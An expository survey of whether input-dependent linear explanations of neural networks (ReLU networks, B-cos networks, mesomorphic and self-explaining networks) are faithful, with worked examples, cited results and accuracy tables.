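# Whether Linear Explanations Are Faithful When Their Weights Depend on the Input

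## How a network's output becomes a weighted sum of its inputs

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input (a pixel in an image, a word in a sentence, an entry in a patient's record) a number for its share of the output. For neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic units, most attribution methods estimate these numbers after training, and different methods often give different numbers. Many networks allow a more direct method, because their output for any one input is exactly that of some linear model, which is a weighted sum of the features. Multiplying each feature by its weight gives numbers that add up to the output. However, the weights hold only for that input, and the network computes them from it. Researchers disagree about whether these numbers show how the network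 reached its output.

### Why a linear model needs no further explanation

A model might price a house at 2,000 euros per square metre of floor, minus 500 euros per year of age. A 20-year-old house of 100 square metres would then cost 200,000 − 10,000 = 190,000 euros, and few people would ask for further explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why such a model is interpretable. Its features are tied to things that someone has observed or measured. Each coefficient gives the size and sign of one feature's effect. The terms add up, so each feature's effect stays separate from the others.

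The same reading works with hundreds of features. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, trained a linear classifier on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The classifier has ten outputs, one per digit, and each output has its own weight for every pixel. In an image of a 3, nearly all the digit's pixels raise the output for "3", and in an image of a 6, most of the digit's pixels lower the output for "1".

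In both examples the coefficients also stay the same for every input, a property that neural networks lack. Anyone who knows the two numbers in the house model can therefore price any house and work out how ten extra square metres would change the price.

### Letting the weights depend on the input

Suppose now that the coefficients may change with the input:

f(x) = W(x)x = w1(x)·x1 + w2(x)·x2 + … + wn(x)·xn

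The *dynamic weights* W(x) are the weights of the linear model that reproduces the network's output for one input x. *Optimising for Interpretability* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2021) and *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) use the term "dynamic linearity" for this input-dependent linear form. The *weight computation* is the part of the network that turns x into W(x). The *contribution* of feature j is its dynamic weight multiplied by its value, wj(x)·xj. *Exactness*, which many papers call completeness, means that the contributions sum to the output.

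Weights and contributions are different quantities. In the house model, the weight for age is −500 for every house, while the contribution is −10,000 for a 20-year-old house and zero for a new one. A feature with the value zero contributes nothing, even if its weight is large. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, warn that this can mislead, since features close to zero generally get low scores. For example, if an image encodes black as zero, a black pixel contributes nothing even when it matters a great deal.

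A small network shows where dynamic weights come from. Its units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The network has two inputs and two such units:

f(x1, x2) = 2·relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x1 + x2)

At the input (3, 1), the first unit receives 3 − 1 = 2 and the second receives 3 + 1 = 4. Both numbers are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the output is 2·2 + 4 = 8. The formula for this input therefore simplifies to 2(x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) = 3x1 − x2, which gives dynamic weights of (3, −1). The contributions are 3·3 = 9 and −1·1 = −1, which add up to the output, 8.

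At (1, 3), the first unit receives −2 and outputs zero, leaving only x1 + x2. The weights are (1, 1), the contributions are 1 and 3, and the output is 4. The network is the same in both cases, but the second feature's contribution is negative in the first case and positive in the second.

Each unit is either on or off, which allows four combinations, and each combination holds in its own region of the plane:

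| Input | First unit | Second unit | Dynamic weights | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | on | on | (3, −1) | 9 and −1 | 8 |
| (1, 3) | off | on | (1, 1) | 1 and 3 | 4 |
| (1, −3) | on | off | (2, −2) | 2 and 6 | 8 |
| (−3, −1) | off | off | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Within a region the network is exactly linear, hence the name *piecewise-linear network*. The weights change abruptly at the border between two regions. The inputs (2.01, 1.99) and (1.99, 2.01) are almost the same, and so are their outputs, 4.04 and 4, but the contributions are 6.03 and −1.99 for the first input and 1.99 and 2.01 for the second.

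This network's weights depend only on whether x1 is greater than x2 and whether x1 + x2 is greater than zero. Neither comparison appears among the contributions. Someone who sees only the contributions 9 and −1 for the input (3, 1) cannot tell that the second feature would have contributed positively to the output if it had been larger than the first.

For a piecewise-linear network, the dynamic weights equal the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input feature changes slightly. Standard software computes the gradient in one backward pass, without anyone having to track the regions by hand. Multiplying the gradient by the input is a well-known attribution method called Input × Gradient.

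### Many layers, one matrix

Deep networks stack many layers of this kind, and the same reasoning applies to the whole stack. In the small network, the first layer is a matrix V1 with the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the second layer is the row V2 = (2, 1). Between them sits a diagonal matrix G(x) that holds the *gates*: a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The network is then

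f(x) = V2 G(x) V1 x

At (3, 1) both gates are 1, and V2 times V1 gives (3, −1). At (1, 3) the first gate is 0, which reduces V2 to (0, 1), and the product is (1, 1). A network with L layers has a longer chain:

f(x) = VL GL−1(x) VL−1 … G1(x) V1 x

Once x is fixed, the factors in the chain are all matrices of constants, so their product is also a matrix, W(x).

In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) proved a general version of this result. It covers convolutional networks (the usual design for images), residual networks (in which some signals skip layers) and recurrent networks (which process sequences), provided that their non-linear steps are piecewise linear and convex, as the ReLU is. For a given input, any such network multiplies the input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Balestriero and Baraniuk read each row of the matrix as a template for one class, which the network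 builds for that input and then compares with it. This reading is attractive because comparing an image with a template is easy to understand, but how the network builds the template is harder to understand.

The factors in the chain also depend on one another. The gates in the fifth layer depend on the signal that reaches them, which depends on the gates in the four layers before it. Computing W(x) therefore requires running the whole network on x first. W(x) combines the outcomes of all the gates into a single matrix, but it does not include the tests that opened or closed them.

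Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, write the output in an equivalent form that shows how much the folding compresses. The output is a sum over paths, each running from an input feature through one unit per layer to the output. If every gate on a path is open, the path adds the value of its feature times the product of the weights along it; otherwise it adds nothing. The small network has four paths, with weight products of 2 and −2 through the first unit and 1 and 1 through the second. At (3, 1) all four are open, and they add 6, −2, 3 and 1. The two paths from x1 add up to its contribution of 9, and the two from x2 add up to its contribution of −1. At (1, 3) only the paths through the second unit are open, and they add 1 and 3.

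The number of paths grows very fast with the number of layers. A network with 784 inputs (one for each pixel in an MNIST image) and three hidden layers of 100 units has 784 million paths. The contributions condense these paths into 784 numbers, each the sum of up to a million terms that may largely cancel.

### What bias terms leave over

So far the sums have been exact because the small network has no *bias terms*, the constants that most networks add inside their units. Suppose the first unit gets a bias of 1:

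f(x1, x2) = 2·relu(x1 − x2 + 1) + relu(x1 + x2)

At (3, 1) the output is now 2·3 + 4 = 10. The dynamic weights are still (3, −1) and the contributions still add up to 8, so the remaining 2 is not attributed to any feature. At (1, 3) the first unit receives −1 and stays off, so the contributions add up to the full output of 4. The general form is therefore f(x) = W(x)x + b(x), where the remainder b(x), like the weights, varies with the input.

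Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved both halves of this in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying the input by any positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. In the original small network, for instance, doubling the input to (6, 2) doubles the output to 16. Because of this scaling, the gradient times the input equals the output. If the network has biases, the output also includes a second sum, of each bias times the gradient of the output with respect to that bias. In the example this sum is 1 × 2, which is the missing 2.

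The remainder can even be the whole output. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x). At x = 2 the ReLU is off, so the gradient is zero and the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant.

In practical image classifiers the remainder is often large. Grabska-Barwińska gave a photograph of a gazelle to ResNet-50, a residual network, which produced a score of 18.3 for the class "gazelle". The contributions at each layer added up to totals far from 18.3, and many of these totals were negative. The main source of the discrepancy seems to be batch normalisation, a step that shifts and rescales the signals inside a network using averages gathered in training. The shift acts as a bias, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that such hidden biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. When Grabska-Barwińska set the biases of more than 20 trained classifiers to zero, most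 of the modern ones stopped working, and the ones that still worked were those without batch normalisation. A review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), cites a result in which a network classified more than 30% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly from the bias part alone. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so guessing would get about 1%.

One remedy is to train networks without biases, which lowers accuracy only slightly. Hesse and colleagues did this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and measured how often the right class was among a network's five best guesses. Removing the biases lowered this figure from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50 and from 90.44% to 90.25% for the older VGG16. However, a network without biases always outputs zero for an input of zeros, which may not suit every task.

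Exact explanations are therefore possible for many networks, but exactness did little to improve the explanations in Grabska-Barwińska's experiment. She removed the biases from ResNet-50 and retrained it, after which the contributions at every layer added up to the retrained network's class score of 20.2. The maps of positive and negative contributions became more accurate, but the best maps of important regions she could extract did not improve. She concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability. Her test measured how much of an image can be removed before the classification changes, so her conclusion covers only one use of explanations and one network.

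### Four sources of dynamic weights

ReLU gates are only one of the mechanisms that make weights depend on the input. The main ones are these:

- **Gates** switch a unit on or off, as in the small network, or scale it by a factor computed from its input, as in the smoother units of many language models.
- **Alignment factors** shrink a unit's output unless its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input, which is the principle of the B-cos networks of Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*.
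- **Attention**, the central mechanism of language models, mixes information from different words in proportions that it computes from the words themselves, and with these proportions held fixed Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, could write a language model's output as a nearly exact weighted sum.
- **A second network** can take in the whole input and put out the coefficients of a linear model directly.

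The weight computation is easiest to see in the last case. In *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023), a deep network reads one row of a table, such as one patient's data, and generates a coefficient for each column. The prediction for that patient is an ordinary linear model with those coefficients. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) presents a later version of the design and treats each generated weight as the feature's effect size and the weight times the feature as its total contribution, as in a textbook regression. *ECG-IMN* (2026) applies the design to heart recordings and describes the original as "yielding faithful local explanations". However, all the non-linear computation happens in the deep network that generates the coefficients, and the user sees only the final multiplication and addition.

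In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the two stages are interwoven. In *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) describe the transformer as a set of simple networks, some of whose outputs serve as the weights of others. They also show that the number of these generated weights grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, while the number of trained weights stays constant. Dynamic weights are thus a normal part of the most widely used AI systems, as well as of designs made for interpretability.

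### Faithfulness, plausibility and the point in dispute

Whether ECG-IMN's description is right depends on what "faithful" means. In the standard definitions, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), *faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether it is faithful or whether the model was right.

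Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between plausibility and faithfulness with a system trained on human-written justifications to justify a model's decisions. Its justifications may persuade readers, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider explanations that are plausible but unfaithful especially dangerous, for example when a judge relies on a model's explanation of why a defendant is likely to reoffend. They also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. A contribution map that neatly outlines the bird in a photograph is plausible, but the neat outline is not evidence that the map is faithful.

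The definition of faithfulness does not specify what a network's "reasoning process" is. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers fill this gap with three working assumptions, though they do not endorse all three. The first is that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it explains them differently. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs should receive similar explanations. The third is that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption built into any list of contributions. The small ReLU network fails the second test at the border between (2.01, 1.99) and (1.99, 2.01). The definition alone does not settle whether this makes the explanation unfaithful, since one can reply that the network's computation really did change there, because a gate closed, and that a faithful explanation ought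 to change with it.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and that a model its designers call "inherently interpretable" has to pass the same tests as any other. Six years later, researchers still use the definition but dispute the tests. A doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only measure it through proxies whose results vary across tasks and models.

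With dynamic weights, the weighted sum equals the network's output exactly. At (3, 1), the small network's weights are 3 and −1, and its output is 9 − 1. But the sum leaves out how the network arrived at those weights, so it is unclear whether it explains the network's reasoning. Böhle and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in 2021 for ordinary ReLU networks, which compute their linear transformations in a "highly non-linear manner", and linked it to the poor quality of the resulting contributions.

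There are three positions on this question. Böhle and colleagues, in their work on B-cos networks, hold that a single linear map that reproduces the entire computation is a faithful summary of it by construction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola hold that the weights must also change slowly from one input to the next, because otherwise the model looks linear but doesn't behave like a linear model. The third position is that the network makes its decision while computing the weights, before it takes the sum. The main evidence for this is Lakshminarayanan and Singh's finding that a trained ReLU network stores almost everything it has learned in its gates.

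## The view that an exact sum is faithful by construction

Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model of the network they explain. The widely used LIME, for example, runs the network on many altered versions of an input and fits a linear model to the outputs. This model approximates the network and may be wrong in ways its user cannot see. Dynamic weights don't require a second model. The product W(x)x equals the output because it is the network's own arithmetic on this input, multiplied out. Researchers who hold the first of the three positions therefore consider the contributions faithful before anyone has tested them.

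Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, claim that a single linear transform "faithfully summarises the full model computations" of their networks. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, go further and call faithfulness "established by construction", because the predictions decompose exactly into the contributions that serve as explanations. They ask only that an explanation reflect the computation the model performed. The exact sum is also quick to compute, taking 0.62 milliseconds per input on one of their tasks, compared with 291 for a method that optimises a new explanation each time.

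### Inside a B-cos unit

An ordinary unit multiplies its weights w by its input x and adds up the products. This sum equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine measures how well the two vectors align, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A large output can come from a long w, a long x or close alignment, and you can't tell which from the output alone.

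The B-cos unit changes this formula in two places. It scales the weight vector to length 1, written ŵ, and it multiplies the result by a power of the cosine:

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ·x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The designer chooses B. With B = 1, the extra factor disappears and the unit is linear. Since ŵ·x is the length of x times the cosine, the output has size equal to the length of x times |cos|^B and the same sign as the cosine.

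The input (3, 4), for example, has length 5. Four different weight vectors give these outputs:

| Weight vector | Cosine | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.08 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No output exceeds 5, the length of the input, and only the unit whose weight vector points in exactly the same direction as the input reaches 5. Raising B shrinks the outputs of the partly aligned units but doesn't change the output of the aligned one.

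For a given input, the unit's output is still a weighted sum of the input's entries. With B = 2, the unit with weights (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6, so its dynamic weights are 0.6 times (1, 0), or (0.6, 0). Multiplying 0.6 by the input's first entry, 3, gives the output of 1.8. The factor |cos|^(B−1) acts like the on-or-off gate in a ReLU network but varies smoothly between 0 and 1. It makes the unit non-linear, so a B-cos network doesn't need ReLUs.

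### Stacking the units and training them

Layers of B-cos units collapse into one matrix in the same way as layers of ReLUs. Suppose the first layer has units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B = 2. For the input (3, 4), they output 1.8 and 3.2. A second-layer unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of about 0.991 with these outputs, so its dynamic weights are about (0.595, 0.793) and its output is 3.61. Multiplying the two layers' dynamic weights gives weights of (0.357, 0.635) on the original input. The two inputs contribute 1.07 and 2.54, which add up to 3.61.

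The argument that the weights are meaningful rests on how training shapes them, not on this calculation. Each unit's output is bounded, so the network's output is too. The network reaches its bound only if every unit reaches its own, which requires each unit's weights to align with its input. Training that pushes the output up will therefore push the weights into alignment. So Böhle and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy, a loss function that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and rewards a large output for the right class. A higher B lowers the output of poorly matched weights, which increases the reward for aligning them.

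A toy problem in the same paper shows the effect on a single unit that separates a red cluster of points from another class. The best weights for an ordinary linear classifier depend on both classes, so they change when the other class moves. With a large B, the best weights point at the red cluster whether or not the other class moves. Böhle and colleagues call the ordinary classifier's explanation discriminative and the large-B unit's explanation similarity-based, meaning that the unit classifies a point as red because the point resembles its weight vector.

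B-cos networks also change how images are encoded. A black pixel encoded as zero can never contribute (Section 1), so they store each pixel as six numbers: its red, green and blue values and one minus each of them. Dark and bright pixels then have the same total. The six numbers also give each colour its own direction, whereas in the usual encoding an almost black pixel, (0.001, 0, 0), points in the same direction as a pure red one, (1, 0, 0). Since alignment fixes the direction of the weights, software can turn the weights back into colours. The explanations look like coloured pictures of the object, cut out from its background.

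### Removing the biases, and what replaces them

In their 2023 paper, Böhle and colleagues measured how much the remainder left by biases matters in B-cos networks that keep them. They trained small residual networks on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, with several kinds of normalisation, and examined the gap between each network's two highest class scores. With batch normalisation, the biases accounted for most of the gap. With layer normalisation they were not decisive, and with a third variant they seemed to reduce the gap.

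They therefore set every bias to zero in their convolutional networks. They also dropped the learned shift in the normalisation layers and, in batch normalisation, the subtraction of a stored average. Normalisation also divides the signals by their spread, which depends on the input, and Böhle and colleagues treat this division as another dynamic weight. When Arya and colleagues put the subtraction of the stored average back into one network, accuracy fell by only half a percentage point, but the contributions largely stopped pointing to the right object.

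Böhle and colleagues noticed that certain bias-free models drew large positive contributions for every class from the edges of the image, which are present in every photograph and so can substitute for a bias term. The models then used the object mainly to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The contributions showed this correctly, but people found them harder to interpret. Böhle and colleagues changed the training targets to reduce the benefit of strongly negative scores, and the new models' contributions concentrated on the object. This is good evidence that an exact sum is useful, since it exposed an odd strategy that a method that produces more attractive explanations might have hidden. It also shows that an exact explanation can be hard to interpret, and the remedy in this case was to train a different model.

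In some designs the sum is not quite exact. Vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, add a learned vector to each patch to mark its position. These vectors supply part of the output, which the image's contributions leave out. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge the gap, report that it did not harm interpretability in their experiments, and leave its removal to future work. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) handle the same problem in language models by adding the word and position vectors together and explaining the output in terms of the result, so a word's contribution includes the effect of its position. In the graph networks of Groß and colleagues, information about the links between nodes enters as an added term, but the contributions cover only the nodes and so omit whatever that term adds to the output.

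### Two claims with different support

The defence of B-cos networks combines the claim that the sum is exact with the claim that alignment gives the weights a meaning. Exactness alone cannot distinguish B-cos networks from ReLU networks without biases, because their sums are exact too, as Böhle and colleagues concede in both papers. Groß and colleagues likewise separate "formal exactness" from the interpretive content they think alignment adds.

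Arya and colleagues showed that a conventional image classifier is already a B-cos network with B = 1 and with biases. To display its weights in colour, they kept half of each colour-channel weight on its original channel and applied the other half, with its sign reversed, to the complementary channel. This leaves every output unchanged when the images are normalised. The resulting pictures were still poor because training had not pushed the network's weights to align with its inputs.

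An experiment on CIFAR-10 isolates the role of B. Böhle and colleagues trained a series of bias-free networks in which each neuron passes on the larger of two B-cos outputs. At B = 1 such a network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network. As B rose to 2.5, the weights looked increasingly like the horse or car in the image. The sum is exact at every value of B, so this improvement came from alignment. Accuracy fell slightly, from 93.5% at B = 1 to 92.4% at B = 2.5, after peaking at 93.8% at B = 1.25.

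Ordinary weights are hard to read partly because a feature that carries no signal can still receive a large weight. Suppose one feature measures a signal plus some background, and a second measures the background alone. The best linear model subtracts the second from the first, with weights of 1 and −1. A reader may wrongly conclude that the second feature is evidence against the class, even though the weights describe the linear model correctly. B-cos training makes weights easier to read by discouraging such solutions, so the clearer explanation describes a network that works differently.

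The argument for alignment is also less secure than the algebra behind exactness. It describes the best possible weights, and a trained network need not come close to them. Its bound on the output also assumes weight vectors of length 1, which most of the recent networks do not have. Arya and colleagues point out that a normalisation layer placed after a B-cos layer cancels any rescaling of the weights. They dropped the length restriction and still obtained consistently good results. Alignment probably depends less on the bound than on the cosine factor, which favours well-matched weights over poorly matched ones of the same length.

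Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the weights have aligned. The usual evidence has a weakness because aligned weights resemble the object, which makes the explanation look right to people. Groß and colleagues acknowledge that their scores, which compare explanations with known correct answers, measure plausibility, and they base their claim of faithfulness on the construction alone.

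### From special units to converted language models

The line of work began with *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021). The networks are built from dynamic alignment units, each of which computes a new weight vector for each input and then multiplies the input by it. Each unit is linear once its weights are known, and maximising its average output aligns its weights with its inputs. Stacks of units inherit both properties. For large datasets such as ImageNet, Böhle and colleagues combined these networks with conventional ones. The exact sum then explains the output in terms of signals from an intermediate layer rather than pixels.

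B-cos units replaced this design in 2022 because they can take the place of the linear units in existing architectures. The first version removed batch normalisation and all other non-linear steps except taking the larger of two outputs. The 2023 version restored normalisation and added vision transformers. Attention already has the required input-dependent linear form. Böhle and colleagues kept B = 1 in the layers that compute attention's mixing proportions, which worked best in their experiments, so those layers have no cosine factor.

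Training such models from scratch takes a lot of computation. Arya and colleagues therefore took trained networks, set B to 2 and the biases to zero in one step, and trained them further. On average, the converted models were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than B-cos models trained from scratch, and they reached the same accuracy about five times faster. Some were also more accurate than the conventional networks they came from, but part of that gain was due to the extra training. When Arya and colleagues gave the conventional networks the same extra training, most of them were more accurate than their converted versions, usually by less than a percentage point. They also converted CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Without task-specific training, the converted version's accuracy on ImageNet was 59%, compared with 60% for the original, but on a collection of car models accuracy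 fell from 54% to 37%.

Wang and colleagues applied the conversion to BERT and similar language models that classify text. They chose a lower B of 1.5 and removed the activation functions from the final prediction layers, partly because the dynamic weight of one such function, tanh(x)/x, becomes numerically unstable near zero. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on news topics and hate speech. Groß and colleagues extended the method to graph neural networks, which process items joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. The sum stays exact in these networks only if each node adds up the signals from its neighbours, so their analysis excludes designs that take an average or use attention.

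The cost in accuracy varies widely:

| Network and task | Conventional | B-cos version | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, trained from scratch | 76.1% | 75.9% | Böhle and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, ImageNet, trained from scratch | 82.5% | 77.5% | Böhle and colleagues |
| Smallest vision transformer, ImageNet, trained from scratch | 70.3% | 60.0% | Böhle and colleagues |
| Largest vision transformer, ImageNet, trained from scratch | 75.8% | 75.1% | Böhle and colleagues |
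| Smallest vision transformer, ImageNet, converted | 70.3% | 69.3% | Arya and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 with stronger starting weights, ImageNet, converted | 80.9% | 77.3% | Arya and colleagues |
| BERT, film reviews, converted | 94.1% | 89.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| Graph network, screening of cancer compounds (F1 score) | 0.80 | 0.72 | Groß and colleagues |
| Graph network, digits as graphs (F1 score) | 0.86 | 0.93 | Groß and colleagues |

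For most convolutional networks, the loss is two points or less. It is larger for small transformers trained from scratch and for models that had benefited from carefully tuned training. Böhle and colleagues expect that similar tuning would narrow the gap.

Alignment can also change what a model relies on. Wang and colleagues examined texts containing the word "black" in a hate-speech collection. Annotators had labelled 49% of these texts as toxic. A conventional BERT classified 53% as toxic, while the B-cos version classified 57% as toxic at B = 1.5 and 74% at B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues warn that high values of B can amplify biases in the training data, but add that the explanations make such biases easier to find.

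### A second network that writes the linear model

The mesomorphic networks introduced in Section 1 reach the same form much more directly, since a deep network outputs the coefficients. The 2024 version of this work, Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka's *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, has the network also generate an intercept for each row, so the contributions sum to the output minus that intercept. Training adjusts only the deep network, with a penalty on large coefficients that encourages it to use few features.

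The approach loses little accuracy. On 35 classification tasks, Kadra and colleagues found no significant difference between their model and the same deep network used as an ordinary classifier, and their model did significantly better than logistic regression and decision trees. The explanation is a by-product of the prediction and takes almost no extra time. For these reasons, they speak of "free lunch explainability".

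Unlike B-cos networks, this design does not encourage the weights to resemble the input. Kadra and colleagues offer a different reason to trust the weights: each generated linear model should also work for similar inputs. They tested this on a toy task with two interlocking crescents of points. The linear model generated for one point correctly classified 84% of its 10 nearest neighbours from each class and 77% of its 200 nearest from each class, where guessing would give 50%. The models do carry over to nearby points, but even on this simple task they misclassify about one in six close neighbours.

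Kadra and colleagues justify the contributions by describing a feature's impact as the change in the prediction when that feature is set to zero. Their formula assumes that the coefficients stay as they were for the original row. But setting the feature to zero would give the deep network a different row, and it might then generate different coefficients.

### What the view says about computing the weights

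Kadra and colleagues call the deep network that computes the weights "non-interpretable", but they consider this acceptable because the user only has to read the linear model. In their limitations section, they list one potential drawback, that the generated models are linear, and suggest generating decision trees in future.

Defenders of B-cos networks have a better reply. In a B-cos unit, the same weight vector sets the cosine factor and enters the sum. A pattern therefore receives a high weight because the input resembles it, and the explanation displays that pattern. A ReLU unit's own weights also determine whether it opens, but even the slightest positive match opens it fully, so an open gate is weak evidence of resemblance. In this sense, a B-cos explanation does show something about how its weights arose.

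The weight computation can also be inspected layer by layer, because every unit inside a B-cos network has its own exact linear summary. Böhle and colleagues used these summaries to examine layer 87 of a DenseNet-121 network. They found separate features for bicycle wheels, red bird beaks and faces with headgear, each of which tolerates changes in colour, size and pose. But a single fixed template cannot match a wheel at every size and angle, so the network must adapt the template to each image, and recognising a wheel depends mostly on that adaptation. The final explanation shows the adapted template without the steps that produced it.

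Even for a single unit, the exact sum can omit a feature's effect on the output. In the earlier table, the unit with weights (1, 0) and B = 2 outputs 1.8 for the input (3, 4). In the sum, the first feature contributes all 1.8 and the second contributes 0. If the second feature were 0 instead of 4, the input would align perfectly with the weights and the output would be 3. The second feature therefore lowers the output by 1.2, entirely through the cosine factor, though its contribution is zero in both cases.

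One of the graph tasks shows the same omission on a larger scale. Groß and colleagues built molecules that contain a ring of six carbon atoms with two halogen atoms attached. The network has to identify the halogen and the relative position of the two halogen atoms on the ring. Only the links between atoms encode that position, and in a B-cos graph network the links help determine the weights. In this test, the correct explanation is the set of eight atoms. But that set is the same whether the halogens are neighbours or on opposite sides of the ring, so naming it does not explain why the network chose one position over another.

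The B-cos papers do not list this among their limitations. Groß and colleagues mention the restriction to summed signals, the focus on classification and the missing contributions of links. Arya and colleagues mention models that are slow to convert. Wang and colleagues mention imperfect measures of faithfulness, the lack of comparisons with other explainable models and the narrow range of tasks. But Wang and colleagues write that a faithful explanation should correspond directly to the internal mechanisms that led to the prediction. The cosine factors are among those mechanisms. They also criticize a rival design, in which one network selects words and another predicts from them, as only "seemingly transparent" because neural networks carry out both steps. They do not discuss whether a similar objection applies to a network that computes its own weights.

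## The view that the weights must also change slowly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced *self-explaining neural networks* in 2018, starting with a linear model and letting a deep network produce its coefficients. They concluded that without further constraints, such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network.

Almost any function can be written in the form f(x) = W(x)x. A network could compute a house price by any method, divide it by the floor area and use the result, a price per square metre, as the weight on floor area. The contribution of floor area would then equal the output without explaining anything about how the network computed it. The coefficients of an ordinary linear model are informative because they also hold for other inputs, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want dynamic weights to hold at least for nearby inputs.

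### Two terms in the gradient

Suppose a model prices houses by floor area alone, at a rate that falls as houses get larger: w(x) = 3,000 − 10x euros per square metre. For a house of 200 square metres, the weight is 1,000 and floor area contributes 200,000 euros, which is the whole price. Going by the weight, one more square metre should add about 1,000 euros. But a house of 201 square metres is priced at 198,990 euros, or 1,010 less, because the extra metre also lowers the rate for the other 200.

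The product rule of calculus gives the general form:

∂f/∂xi = wi(x) + x1·∂w1/∂xi + x2·∂w2/∂xi + … + xn·∂wn/∂xi

The first term is the dynamic weight, and the sum of the remaining terms is the effect that feature i has by changing the weights. For the 200-metre house, the weight is 1,000 and the remaining terms sum to 200 × (−10) = −2,000, so the gradient is −1,000. Their sum is zero in an ordinary linear model, but with dynamic weights it can have any size and either sign, and the contributions leave it out. The weights therefore describe the model's local behaviour only where this sum is small.

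At the input (3, 4), the B-cos unit from Section 2 with weights (1, 0) and B = 2 has dynamic weights (0.6, 0) but gradient (0.984, −0.288). The dynamic weights omit the second feature's effect through the cosine factor, which is the −0.288 in the gradient. For a single unit, the gap between the dynamic weights and the gradient closes when the input aligns perfectly with the unit's weights, so training for alignment may shrink it but is not guaranteed to. An explanation can be exact and fairly well aligned and still fail the test that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set.

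### How slow is slow enough

Their formal condition is called *local difference-boundedness*. For every input x0 there must be a distance δ and a constant L such that

‖W(x) − W(x0)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x0‖ whenever ‖x − x0‖ < δ

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Both δ and L may vary from one input to another. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought a single bound for all inputs too restrictive, since they only want neighbouring inputs to have similar weights.

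That freedom makes the condition weak. The small ReLU network from Section 1 satisfies it with L = 0 everywhere except exactly on the borders between regions, because its weights are constant within each region. At (2.01, 1.99), any δ below 0.014, the distance to the border, works. To measure how fast weights change, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore fix the size of the neighbourhood and search it for the largest ratio of weight change to input change. Between (2.01, 1.99) and (1.99, 2.01), the weights change from (3, −1) to (1, 1), which gives a ratio of 100.

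During training they add a penalty that is easier to compute, λ·‖∇f(x) − W(x)‖, to the usual loss. The difference between the gradient ∇f(x) and the weights W(x) is the second part of the gradient, and λ sets how much accuracy the training may give up for stability. The penalty suits a design in which a second network generates the weights, since those weights normally change continuously with the input. It doesn't work for an ordinary ReLU network without biases, where the gradient equals the dynamic weights and the penalty is therefore zero even at (2.01, 1.99), right next to a jump.

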